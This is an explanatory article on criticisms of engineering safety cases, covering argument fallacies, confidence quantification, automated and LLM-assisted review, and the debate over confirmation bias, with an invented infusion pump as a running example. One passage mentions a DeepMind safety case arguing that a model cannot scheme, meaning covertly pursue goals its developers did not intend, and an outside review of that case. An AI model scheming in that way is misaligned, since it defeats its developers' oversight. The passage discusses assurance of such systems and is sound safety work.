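# Criticisms of safety cases: fallacies, confirmation bias and compliance without safety

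## What a safety case is and what can go wrong with one

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The organisation that builds or runs the system usually writes it, and a regulator, customer or independent assessor reads it before the system goes into service. Engineers write safety cases for oil platforms, nuclear reactors, railway signalling, military aircraft and medical devices, and since 2024 researchers have proposed them for advanced AI models. Critics object that the arguments often contain fallacies, that an engineer who sets out to show that a system is safe will tend to conclude that it is, and that many cases record compliance with procedures without making the system safer.

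A safety case is a type of assurance case, a wider term that covers any critical property of a system, including security. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an assurance case as "a reasoned and compelling argument" that a system will do what it is meant to do, with evidence to back the argument up. The claim includes the system's stated use and environment, because a machine that is safe on a hospital ward with a nurse nearby may be dangerous in a patient's bedroom.

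### Claim, argument and evidence

*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) divides an assurance case into three parts. The claim states the property to be established, which in a safety case is safety. The evidence consists of facts about the system's design, construction and tested behaviour. The argument gives the reasons for thinking that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. In any assurance case of realistic size, the argument is a hierarchy in which smaller claims support larger ones and evidence supports the smallest.

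Older methods of assurance left out the argument. According to Rushby, standards and guidelines essentially specify only the evidence that a developer must produce. His main example is DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, which set 71 objectives for the most critical software. Rushby thinks the passage on reviewing the software's high-level requirements is meant to support a claim that those requirements correctly represent what the whole aircraft system needs. Some of the objectives clearly support that claim, because they check that nothing is missing, wrong or extraneous. The connection is less clear for five others, and DO-178C gives no explicit rationale for them. Rushby suggests that some of these support the claim indirectly. For instance, if the requirements are verifiable, one can have more confidence that the engineers carried out the main checks correctly.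 A safety case would state that reasoning explicitly, so that readers could dispute it.

### An invented infusion pump

An infusion pump is a bedside machine that pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. The pump described here, its tests and all the numbers are invented, but real pump makers do write safety cases. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, recommends in its *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* that they present their safety information as a safety assurance case. Chapman (2015), in *The Role of Evidence in the Review of Infusion Pumps*, quotes the FDA's definition, which calls for "valid scientific evidence" and for an argument in proportion to the pump's potential risk and complexity.

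The maker of the invented pump wants to claim that it will not deliver a dangerous overdose. Its engineers have identified two hazards. The motor might run faster than the set rate, or a nurse might key in a rate that is too high, such as 50 millilitres an hour instead of 5. The engineers fitted a sensor that cuts the power if the motor runs too fast, and it worked all 500 times they forced the motor to overspeed on the bench. They also wrote a software limit to guard against the keying error. In a trial, 40 nurses keyed in 1,000 prescriptions, 100 of them deliberately above the limit, and the software blocked all 100.

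Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, turns an argument like this into a diagram. Each element has a shape, a label and a short text.

| Label | Element and shape | Text in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal (rectangle) | The pump will not deliver a dangerous overdose |
| C1 | Context (rounded rectangle) | Adult patients on general wards; a dangerous overdose is more than the hospital's maximum hourly dose for an adult |
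| S1 | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument over each identified hazard |
| A1 | Assumption (oval marked "A") | Motor overspeed and keying errors are the only credible causes of a dangerous overdose |
| G2 | Goal (rectangle) | If the motor runs too fast, the pump stops before it delivers a dangerous overdose |
| G3 | Goal (rectangle) | If a nurse keys in a rate above the limit, the pump does not run at that rate |
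| Sn1 | Solution (circle) | Bench test report: 500 forced overspeeds |
| Sn2 | Solution (circle) | Nurse trial report: 100 entries above the limit |

The diagram starts with the top claim, G1. Lines with solid arrowheads, which GSN calls SupportedBy, run from G1 to the strategy S1, from S1 to the subclaims G2 and G3, from G2 to the bench test report, and from G3 to the report of the nurse trial. GSN calls a reference to an item of evidence a "solution". Lines with hollow arrowheads, called InContextOf, connect G1 to its context C1 and S1 to its assumption A1. GSN also has an oval marked "J" for a justification, which explains why the author chose a particular claim or approach; the pump case has none. The arrows may not form a loop, so no claim can support itself, even indirectly.

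The main alternative to GSN, Claims-Argument-Evidence, differs mainly in its shapes and the direction of its arrows, according to Rushby, though its users tend to write longer justifications for each step.

By drawing the arrows from G1 through S1 to G2 and G3, the engineers assert that the top claim is true if both subclaims are, but drawing the arrows doesn't make this so. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group says that GSN only documents an asserted argument, and that readers must decide for themselves whether the support is adequate. The group expects the diagram to improve discussion, because an assessor can point at a particular box and ask what justifies it.

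### Why true evidence can leave the claim false

Safety arguments are inductive rather than deductive, so true premises make the conclusion more credible but do not guarantee it. Rushby attributes this to the size of the task, since complete assurance would require engineers with finite time and money to think of every circumstance the system will meet and everything that could go wrong. Every item of evidence in a safety case can therefore be accurate and the system still be unsafe. The pump example shows several ways this happens.

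The step from the bench test to G2 has a statistical gap. If the sensor fails once in every 200 overspeeds and the trials are independent, its chance of passing all 500 is 0.995 to the power of 500, or about 8 per cent. A clean result therefore makes such a sensor unlikely but doesn't rule it out. The test conditions leave a larger gap. The engineers forced overspeeds on new pumps in a laboratory. A sensor with four years of dust and disinfectant on it may behave differently, and no number of further tests on new pumps would reveal that.

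Suppose that G2 and G3 are both true without exception. The drug hangs in a bag above the patient. A nurse opens the pump's door to change the tubing and forgets to close the clamp, and gravity empties the bag into the patient's vein. The patient has received a dangerous overdose, although the motor has not run too fast and nobody has keyed in a wrong rate. Both test reports are accurate, and the fault is in A1, the assumption that the engineers had found every credible cause.

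The problem with C1 is that it defines a dangerous overdose as a dose above the hospital's maximum for an adult. A frail patient who weighs 40 kilograms may come to harm at a lower dose. G1 could therefore be true by the engineers' definition and still mislead a doctor who takes "dangerous" in its ordinary sense.

Counting A1 as a premise would make the step to G1 deductive. If only two things can cause an overdose and the pump prevents both, no overdose will occur. All the doubt is then about A1, which is very hard to support because it concerns what the engineers have not thought of. Rushby argues that an assumption differs little from any other subclaim, because the conclusion depends on all of them. GSN does separate them. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", so GSN requires no evidence for A1, the weakest element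 of the pump case.

The group have added two extensions to GSN for doubts of this sort. One is the confidence argument, a separate argument about how far a reader can trust a particular element or link. They illustrate it with a hypothetical insulin pump, where one doubt is that the design documents may no longer describe a pump that a patient has altered. They answer that there are no reports of patients tampering with pumps, and that checks inside the pump would very probably reveal it. The other extension lets a reviewer add a defeater to the diagram, meaning a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. A reviewer of the invented pump could add a goal that reads "Gravity can empty the bag when the door is open", with an arrow that challenges A1. In the group's example process, A1 then counts as defeated until somebody defeats the challenge, perhaps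 by pointing to an automatic clamp that closes with the door's latch.

These extensions let engineers record doubt, but they do not establish how much doubt is acceptable. Rushby concluded in 2015 that there was no really satisfactory or generally agreed way to assess an inductive argument. Whether a safety case is strong enough remains a matter of judgement.

### Who asks for safety cases

Regulators can take two broad approaches to a dangerous product. Under prescriptive regulation, they tell the developer which design features or procedures to use. For example, they might require an infusion pump to have a clamp that closes whenever the door opens. Under goal-based regulation, they set the outcome and leave the developer to argue that the product achieves it. The pump's maker could choose any design but would have to show that the pump will not deliver a dangerous overdose. Safety cases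 belong mainly to the goal-based approach, because a regulator who has not dictated the design needs another reason to accept it.

Rushby writes that prescription came before safety cases. Investigators studied accidents, and industries then adopted practices to prevent them from happening again. He considers this effective when people apply it diligently, as with building codes. Its weakness is that it relies on lessons from past accidents, which matters more as systems become more complex and less like their predecessors. In the example of the invented pump, however, a clamp rule written after earlier accidents with open doors would have protected the patient from a hazard that the maker's own analysis missed.

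In practice, regimes mix the two. DO-178C focuses on what a developer must achieve, but its objectives codify past practice. It accepts alternative methods if the developer can explain why they meet the objectives. Rushby also gives the best evidence in favour of DO-178C, which is that as of 2015, investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to faulty software, although they had traced some to faulty software requirements. He adds that this record is weaker evidence about new kinds of system.

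Britain has relied on safety cases more than most countries. Its nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965, and nuclear site licences still require them. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Parliament responded in part by requiring offshore operators to submit safety cases to the regulator for acceptance. The Ministry of Defence requires them from its suppliers. Railway operators had to write them from the 1990s until safety certificates replaced them in 2006, and makers of signalling equipment still write them under a European standard.

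AI developers came to the method much later. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed safety cases for the most capable models and noted that aviation and nuclear power already used them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that this proposal and another early one explicitly justified safety cases by their use in other industries. Evidence about how well safety cases work in those industries therefore bears directly on the argument for using them in AI.

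OpenAI has since begun to adopt the idea. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman* that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in September 2026 that it now prepares "explicit safety cases" before training runs that it expects to increase capability significantly. But two weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it will be to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. It is therefore safer to read Altman's phrase as referring to structured safety documents that may fall short of a full case. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described layered safeguards, such as sandboxing and monitoring, and a safety review that a model and its safeguards must pass before the model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. An advisory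 group inside OpenAI may check those decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, whereas a British offshore operator must satisfy a government regulator.

### Three targets of criticism

People who criticise safety cases are often criticising different things, and an answer to one objection may leave another untouched.

Some objections concern the reasoning in the written argument. An assessor who has never met the pump's engineers can read the diagram, see that nothing supports A1, and reject the step to G1. Researchers have catalogued the fallacies found in safety arguments. A fallacy is a recognisable pattern of reasoning in which the premises do not support the conclusion as they appear to. Better training or a stricter notation might help with these flaws.

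Another objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes or has set out to show, and to read evidence as supporting it. An engineer whose task is to show that the pump is safe may plan tests of the sensor and the software limit, both of which she expects to pass, but never watch a nurse change the tubing at a bedside. Every sentence she writes can be sound even if her search for evidence was one-sided, and checking the document's logic will not reveal a test that nobody thought to run. Rushby regards confirmation bias as a problem for reviewers too, and the safety engineer Nancy Leveson has made it a central objection to the method.

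Critics also object to the practice of requiring safety cases. Suppose a consultant writes the case after the pump's design is final, the regulator's staff confirm that every expected heading is there, and nobody on the wards reads it. The argument might be valid and the consultant fair, but the case would not have changed the pump. This is a compliance case, which shows that the maker took the required steps but not why those steps make this pump safe. The British government's Nimrod review of 2009, the best-known official criticism of safety cases, repeatedly makes complaints of this kind. Testing them requires looking beyond the document at what designers and operators did differently because a safety case was required.

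## Fallacies found in real safety arguments

Most of what is known about fallacies in real safety arguments comes from *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006). Two of the four researchers independently read three published safety cases, marked each passage where the reasoning seemed faulty and noted why. They compared notes and agreed on 45 fallacies. Knight, Greenwell and Holloway (2005) had already described this case study in a technical report with the same title, so the two publications are not separate evidence.

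While studying accidents, the group had analysed several failed systems, including one that should have warned that an airliner was flying too low, and suspected that faulty arguments had made people overconfident. To find out whether such arguments are common, they collected eight public safety arguments from fields such as rail, car and nuclear engineering. They chose the three that readers without specialist knowledge could most easily assess.

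### Three safety cases and two reviewers

Two of the cases came from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. One supported a plan to reduce the minimum vertical separation between aircraft so that more could share the same airspace. The other was a preliminary study for a single safety case covering the airspace of all the member states. The third case concerned a proposed store for radioactive waste in the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland. The argument was that the clay was stable enough for the store to meet its safety requirements for at least ten million years.

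| Safety case | What the reviewers read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Caught by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical separation | Nine pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Opalinus Clay | 22 pages of text | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | Two pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| All three | | 27 | 26 | 8 | 45 |

About two-thirds of the fallacies in the separation case were failures of relevance. One claim was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. It had four supporting premises, but only one was relevant to validity. The other three were that aspects of the training programme had been specified. A badly designed course can have a complete specification, so those premises could be true even if the training were useless.

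The whole-airspace study contained two arguments that the airspace is safe, one based on geographic areas and the other on air traffic rules. Neither covered what happens between areas. When a controller in one region hands an aircraft over to a controller in the next, the handover can go wrong even if both regions follow their own rules. Both reviewers marked this as fallacious composition, which means inferring that a whole has some property because its parts do, without considering how the parts interact.

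Both reviewers found the Opalinus Clay case the most convincing of the three. Reviewer A mostly criticised it for leaving claims unsupported. For example, the case stated that uncertainties had been treated conservatively but gave no evidence of this. It also relied on an expert panel to choose which scenarios to analyse, without saying which ones the panel had rejected or why.

The two reviewers agreed on only 8 of the 45 fallacies, or 18 per cent. Greenwell and colleagues call the disparity significant and attribute part of it to repetition. The separation case repeated one faulty inference 15 times, and reviewer B flagged every instance while reviewer A flagged only the first few. If A had flagged them all, the overlap would have been 19 out of 45. But if the repeated inference counts as a single mistake, the overlap is 5 out of 31, or 16 per cent. Repetition also can't explain why each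 reviewer marked two passages in that case as ambiguous, with none in common.

The reviewers later agreed that one of reviewer A's marks, in the Opalinus Clay case, was a mistake. They accepted the other 45, so when only one reviewer marked a fallacy, the other seems usually to have missed it rather than judged the argument sound. A third reader would probably have found more fallacies.

This is good evidence that fallacies get into published safety cases, but poor evidence of how often. The sample was small, and the group chose it for readability. Both EUROCONTROL cases, which account for 43 of the 45 fallacies, were preliminary. The reviewers assessed only the GSN diagrams in those two cases, so some of the support they found missing may have been in the surrounding text. They were also testing their own hypothesis that fallacies are prevalent. They judged the form of the arguments rather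 than the safety of the systems, so flight crews might be very well trained even though three premises about their training are irrelevant.

Reviewers have since found similar faults in AI safety. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case arguing that an AI model was incapable of scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers checked the logic of every element and found an incomplete top claim, poorly defined terms and steps with no stated reason for accepting them. Two people each reviewed a separate branch of the argument and then criticised the other's work. This divided the labour efficiently, but it does not measure how many faults two independent readers would both have caught.

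### From five lists to 33 fallacies

Greenwell and colleagues wanted a list of fallacies that engineers with no training in logic could use. They started from five general catalogues with 339 entries in total, many of them duplicates, and removed 235.

| Entries removed | Number | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional appeals | 25 | The authors assumed that safety arguments do not contain them |
| Malicious fallacies | 47 | The authors assumed that nobody writing a safety case is trying to deceive |
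| Formal and syllogistic fallacies | 48 | These occur in deductive arguments, which a machine can check |
| Causal fallacies | 12 | Safety arguments rarely try to show that one event caused another |
| Other exclusions | 69 | Unlikely in a safety case, too broad, or relevant only to refutations |
| Near-duplicates | 34 | The authors merged them with similar entries |

The remaining 104 entries overlapped heavily, and the authors consolidated them into 33 fallacies.

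They first sorted these into the philosopher T. Edward Damer's three groups: relevance, acceptability and sufficiency. This worked badly because a reviewer has to know what is wrong with an argument before looking it up under one of these headings. Some fallacies also fitted more than one group. Damer treats the fallacy of composition as an unacceptable inference, but an engineer can often repair the argument by adding evidence about how the parts interact, which makes the fallacy look like a problem of sufficiency.

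The authors therefore grouped the fallacies mainly by the type of argument in which they occur. A reviewer reading a statistical argument can look up the mathematical fallacies before suspecting an error, and needs to remember only eight categories. The table defines one fallacy from each category.

| Category | Fallacy | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | Circular argument | The claim reappears as one of its own premises |
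| Diversionary arguments | Irrelevant premise | A premise has no bearing on the claim |
| Fallacious appeals | Appeal to common practice | The author treats a practice as safe because many people follow it |
| Mathematical fallacies | Unrepresentative sample | The cases tested differ in some important way from those the claim covers |
| Unsupported assertions | Arguing from ignorance | The author treats a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it |
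| Anecdotal arguments | False dichotomy | The author considers two possibilities and overlooks others |
| Omission of key evidence | Fallacious composition | The author infers that the whole is safe because each part is, and ignores interactions |
| Linguistic fallacies | Equivocation | A word changes its meaning between premise and conclusion |

Four of these could easily occur in the safety case for the invented infusion pump. The engineers tested the overspeed sensor only on new pumps, which are an unrepresentative sample of the pumps on the wards. They would be arguing from ignorance if they justified assuming that an overdose has only two causes by saying that nobody had reported a third. The case would contain fallacious composition if they concluded that the pump was safe because the sensor and the software limit each worked alone, but the pump restarted with the limit switched off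 whenever the sensor cut the power. A reader would equivocate if she took "dangerous" in its everyday sense instead of the engineers' narrower one.

Even a correct label may not settle whether an argument is bad. According to the taxonomy, an argument from a lack of counter-evidence is not fallacious if its author cites a thorough enough search for such evidence. The pump's engineers might have watched nurses at work for a year, or only asked their colleagues. Judging whether a search was thorough enough takes knowledge of pumps and hospitals as well as logic. The passage that reviewer A marked by mistake in the Opalinus Clay case was an argument of this type.

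Some of the exclusions are also open to question. Greenwell and colleagues left out wishful thinking because an author is very unlikely to cite her own wishes as evidence that a system is safe. That is true of the text, but her wishes can still influence which evidence she looks for. The study also assumed, without testing, that there was no deception. It excluded the straw man, among other fallacies, as malicious, but an engineer can commit it in good faith by answering a weaker objection than the one a critic raised.

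Two other exclusions fit poorly with the group's own findings. Reviewer A recorded four cases of "hasty inductive generalization", which means offering too little evidence for a claim, and three of "drawing the wrong conclusion". Together these make up 7 of the 45 fallacies. The authors excluded the first because it covers most of the others, so a reviewer could presumably file those four cases under narrower names. They give no specific reason for excluding the second. They acknowledge that some excluded fallacies may turn out to be common, and they designed the list so that others could add to it.

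The more important question is whether the taxonomy helps anyone find fallacies. Controlled trials were planned in which students and professional engineers would review a set of safety arguments and mark the fallacious ones. Comparing an experimental group's scores with a control group's would have shown how much the taxonomy helped. Twenty years later, nobody appears to have published any results.

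### Putting a number on confidence

Two careful readers can disagree this much, and researchers have proposed many ways to replace their judgement with a calculation. An assessor typically rates each item of evidence, and a formula combines the ratings into a figure for confidence in the top claim. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such techniques. They tried to reproduce each technique's published example and then alter it slightly until the result became implausible. They succeeded with nine. Of the other three, two had no worked example they could replicate, and the third's example did not lend itself to alteration.

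In one example, Graydon and Holloway used an argument about 21 hazards. With good evidence on all of them, the technique rated the support for the safety claim at 0.801 out of 1. They then cut the rating of the evidence on one hazard from 0.8 to 0.05. Support fell only to 0.765, and the technique still counted the argument as acceptable. The good evidence on the other 20 hazards masked the fact that the engineers had no real grounds to think they had eliminated this one.

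Next they described nineteen of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard. The system and the evidence stayed the same, but support for the safety claim dropped to 0.079 and the argument became unacceptable. Engineers have some freedom in how they divide hazards, so with this technique they could change the verdict by grouping the hazards differently.

Another technique used the premise that engineers had eliminated two hazards to calculate confidence that their system was safe. One input was the assessor's confidence that the engineers had identified all the hazards. When Graydon and Holloway lowered this input from 99.9 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 90 per cent to 86 per cent. For the pump, this would mean that an assessor who was almost certain that the engineers had missed a hazard should still be confident that the pump was safe.

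Little evidence supported the techniques. Graydon and Holloway found empirical assessments of only two. In a survey about one, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but they were giving an opinion after a presentation. The other was tested in an experiment with 31 master's students. Its results differed from the students' judgements by about as much as those judgements changed when the students repeated an assessment. Graydon and Holloway call this encouraging, but the experimenters had used the same data to set the technique's parameters and to test it.

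A formula that fails in extreme cases may still do better on average than an unaided reader. Graydon and Holloway accept this possibility but say that showing it would take experiments or historical studies. The 2006 results suggest that unaided readers would be fairly easy to outperform. But until somebody makes the comparison, a precise figure may persuade people to trust an assessment more than they should, which the taxonomy calls pseudo-precision.

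### Detecting fallacies by machine

Another response to unreliable readers is to have software look for the fallacies. GSN tools can check that the arrows in a diagram connect properly, but they don't analyze the text in each box. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2016), Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues proposed translating that text into predicate logic, a formal language for stating properties and relations. They built a small vocabulary from the same whole-airspace study that the 2006 reviewers read, and described how software could detect six kinds of fallacy.

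Their software for detecting fallacious composition looks for arguments of the form "part 1 is safe and part 2 is safe, therefore the system is safe". It reports a fallacy if the argument does not include a premise that the parts do not interact. The main weakness is that an engineer can avoid this report by adding that premise, whether or not it is true. She also has to translate the argument into logic first, and any ambiguity she resolves wrongly will be invisible afterwards. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they had not adequately evaluated the method, and suggest running it on the cases from the 2006 study to see whether it finds the same fallacies.

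*Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations* (Ul Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez, 2018) presents a tool that checks a model of the development process for missing evidence before generating the safety argument from the corrected model. In the paper's one example, the control software for a satellite, the tool compared the skills required for each role with the certificates on record. It reported that an engineer's record lacked a university degree and experience with certain software, and that the team leader's record had no evidence of skills. Finding these gaps is useful, but the paper claims too much when it describes the resulting arguments as "free from the fallacies". The tool checks only that a record exists, and a team with complete certificates can still omit an important test.

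Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015), doubts that translating safety arguments into logic improves them enough to justify the cost. The translation may also reduce the number of people who can read them. For example, a ward nurse might spot the problem with the clamp if the pump's argument were in plain English, but would be unlikely to read predicate logic.

Language models can work directly with the text, so they avoid the translation step. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) asked four models to review human-written safety cases and other assurance cases against the four criteria in the GSN standard, which range from basic comprehension to finding defeaters. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models identified some real problems, but they also invented others and made comments too general to be useful, and Yu and colleagues concluded that human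 reviewers were still needed. Much stronger models have come out since. The study scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, which doesn't measure what share of an argument's fallacies a model finds.

Other researchers have asked models to suggest defeaters, or reasons for doubt. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports on 171 of these, generated for a car's adaptive cruise control and for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own beams. One was that the collider's case relied entirely on a single monitoring system to detect dangerous beam losses. Only about 5 per cent were hallucinations that could not be repaired. When eight practitioners tried the method, they added about 32 per cent of the suggestions to their cases, and the model and the people each found defeaters that the other had missed. Viger argues that the risk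 of bad suggestions is acceptable because they create false doubt rather than false confidence. That holds as long as engineers don't take a short list of suggestions as a sign that they have thought of everything.

Judging which suggestions are good is harder. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analysed scores from two safety experts, who had rated how well each of these defeaters stated what was wrong, where and why, on a scale from 0 to 2. Agreement between the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.024 to 0.442, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the amount expected by chance. The lowest value was for the "why" scores in the cruise control case, where the experts agreed on 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56 per cent. Both had given most of them the top score, so chance alone would have produced about 57 per cent agreement.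 Kappa can understate agreement when scores bunch together like this, but even the highest value showed only moderate agreement.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a classifier to give the scores. Its average F1 score, which combines how many of its labels are right with how many of the right labels it finds, was 0.84 out of 1. But they trained it only on defeaters that the two experts had scored alike, and they counted a score as correct if it matched the experts' score. The classifier may therefore be more consistent than a person but no better at recognising a serious doubt.

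In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) found 14 works on the subject, 8 of which tested whether the idea worked. Some of the tests asked a model about the rules of a notation, which it could have learned from online manuals. Others checked whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written. Those examples were small, came from academic papers and were older than the models' training data, so a model might have been repeating them. Graydon and Lehman concluded that the studies had not shown that the LLMs were effective. They also worry that checking a model's output is a different task from writing an argument, and that nobody knows how well engineers do that checking.

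Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, gives more weight to people's weaknesses. He expects automation to come to engineering anyway, and says that engineers, who now have to justify using AI, may in future have to justify not using it. The 2006 reviewers' results lend some support to his premise, but they do not show that a machine would have done better.

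Graydon and Lehman suggest that it may not be enough for a language model to find defeaters better than unaided people do. If the model has learned the common patterns of defeaters, a checklist of those patterns could perhaps help engineers just as much. The 2006 taxonomy is such a checklist for fallacies. Researchers could plant known fallacies in realistic safety arguments and compare reviewers who had the taxonomy, a current language model, both or neither.

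## Does arguing for safety invite confirmation bias?

Reviewers can find fallacies in a written safety case, but they cannot see which tests its author never thought to run. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety cases encourage such omissions. She was a consultant to the US presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill when many people were recommending safety cases as the solution. She studied the method and, in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), argued against basing American regulation on it. Leveson (2014) summarised her reasons on a mailing list for safety engineers, in a thread called *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*. She put confirmation bias first, ahead of doubts about regulators' expertise and resources and about the method's record on accidents.

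With its unstated steps filled in, her argument about bias is:

1. A safety case gives its author the goal of showing that the system is safe.
2. People with that goal tend to look for evidence that supports it and to give too little weight to evidence against it.
3. Reviewers who receive the finished argument are prone to the same bias.
4. Regulators will therefore pass unsafe systems more often than if they required developers to follow set procedures, such as a rigorous hazard analysis.

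Leveson makes the conclusion conditional on nobody having found a way to combat the bias. Her summary relies on general psychology and her observation that most of the published safety cases she has seen were incorrect, and it cites no experiment on safety cases. Haste or lack of skill could also produce an incorrect case. Still, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, wrote in 2021 that some objections to the method rest on false premises but that the risk of confirmation bias is credible.

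### What counts as confirmation bias

Much of the debate took place on the same mailing list. In a second thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, Peter Ladkin (2014), a professor at the University of Bielefeld, objected that "confirmation bias" originally had a narrower meaning. Someone believes a claim, acts and experiences the world as if it were true, and for that reason alone comes to believe it more strongly. His example was a vicar who speeds downhill on a bicycle with poor brakes and has never yet met a car at the bottom. Ladkin thought that little of this applied to safety cases.

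Leveson replied that psychologists do not define confirmation bias that way, and she seems to be right. The consultancy Chaco Canyon, citing a 1998 paper by the psychologist Raymond Nickerson, uses the broader definition, which includes one-sided searches for evidence.

Ladkin also found it hard to call a belief biased if it turned out to be true. Derek Jones (2014) answered that the bias does not disappear just because the belief is true. If the infusion pump's engineers never looked for a third cause of overdose, and there happened not to be one, their conclusion would be true only by luck. Ladkin made an exception for luck, so he and Jones disagreed less than it appeared.

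Ladkin also makes a stronger objection to Leveson's argument, which is that some systems turn out to be acceptably safe even though the arguments for their safety have many flaws. So even if most published safety cases are incorrect, it doesn't follow that regulators have approved many unsafe systems, which we would expect if her conclusion were right.

But Ladkin conceded that people may believe a safety case because it is long and because honest, dedicated people worked hard on it, and he thought this bias deserved its own name. A regulator who approves the pump for those reasons has made the mistake Leveson is worried about, even if it isn't confirmation bias.

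Tracy White (2014), who has written several safety cases, offered a counterexample from his own work. He agreed that an author starts out intending to argue that the system is safe. He once set out to make that argument for an emergency door release on a passenger train, which an official inquiry into a rail accident had recommended. But he found that the release increased the risk, and that removing or disabling it would make the train safer overall. However, one success that an author remembers cannot show how often other authors miss such evidence.

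White added that an author who ignores unfavourable results is being dishonest, and could do the same under prescriptive regulation. This is true of results that exist, but the pump's engineers had no result about gravity to ignore, because nobody had thought to open the door with the clamp undone.

### Whether reviewers share the bias

Ladkin asked why, if confirmation bias is such a problem, it does not affect the engineers who approve aircraft designs on behalf of the US aviation regulator. They too read documents that a manufacturer has prepared to win approval. Tom Ferrell (2014), replying in the *NYTimes* thread, credited the system's structure. He said that several of these engineers and government specialists look at most of the data, in effect checking one another's work, and ask many "what-ifs". At least one of them is meant to be free of the project's cost and schedule pressures.

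Ferrell did not think aviation was immune. He said the system breaks down when political pressure intrudes, or when reviewers check the format of the data rather than its technical content, which he was seeing more and more often. He expected the same problems if safety cases became the norm. On his account, the protection comes from several independent reviewers, and a regulator could arrange that under either approach.

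Ladkin similarly pointed out that assessors receive documents containing arguments and evidence whether or not anyone calls them a safety case. He knew companies that presented the same material for the same equipment under both systems, so he saw no reason for a systematic psychological difference. He based this on his experience of teaching logic and of working with six to twelve assessors, whose approach seemed to him the same in both settings. This is weak evidence that the assessors were unbiased, because they could share a bias without noticing it, but it is enough that Leveson should have to show a difference.

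Ladkin also cited a study that he said had established that confirmation bias plays no role in people's ability to detect logical fallacies. Even if that is correct, a reviewer might spot every fallacy in the pump's safety case and still not think of the clamp, which takes a different skill.

Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea oil and gas for the British government in the 1990s, accepted that Leveson had made important points about bias. In his review of *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, first written in 2011, he replied that this was why British and Australian offshore regulators put so much emphasis on rigorously challenging safety cases. He thought her paper paid too little attention to the role of an effective regulator. Wilkinson helped to develop both countries' regimes, so he knew them well but was also defending his own work. His reply shows that the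 regulators intended to act as opponents of the case, but it contains no evidence on how often they found what the authors had missed.

Andrew Rae, then at the University of York, suggested several experiments. Researchers could tell some reviewers beforehand that a system was probably safe and see whether those reviewers found fewer errors. They could also test whether writing out the argument makes its weaknesses easier or harder to find. Rae proposed that people on opposite sides of such a dispute design the experiment together.

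### How much a fixed process leaves to choice

Leveson's comparison depends on prescriptive regulation being less open to bias. Les Chambers, who had written a safety case for an underground railway in Asia, doubted this. He said that a developer presents evidence to a regulator under any regime, and that the facts presented can be selective. Leveson replied that following a specific process is not subject to confirmation bias, because the developer does not have to select what information to give the regulator and nothing in the process involves disregarding negative evidence.

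This reply is stronger when the requirement is specific. If a rule requires every pump to have a clamp that closes when the door opens, an inspector can open the door and look, so the maker has almost no evidence to select. But when a rule requires the maker to analyse the pump's hazards, somebody still has to decide which hazards to consider. Engineers who are confident in their design may stop looking too soon, and so follow the required process without considering gravity.

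Wilkinson pointed out that prescriptive rules also rest on an assumption, that a system will be safe if people follow them. No individual manufacturer has to defend that assumption, even for a new design where past accidents are little guide. Leveson's argument is therefore strongest for familiar products with detailed rules, and weaker where engineers must use judgement whichever approach the regulator takes.

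### Arguing from doubt

Another response is to keep the safety case but change the author's task. Engineers list reasons why a claim might be wrong and try to eliminate them, instead of collecting support for it. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) bases its version on eliminative induction, an idea it traces to Francis Bacon. Confidence in a claim grows as people find reasons to doubt it and show that those reasons are false.

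They write a typical step in an assurance case as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where E is the evidence, C is the claim, and R, S and T are defeaters. The dots are there because nobody can ever list every defeater. Each defeater attacks a different part of the step. In the invented pump example, the claim is that the pump stops in time if its motor runs too fast, and the evidence is the 500 bench tests.

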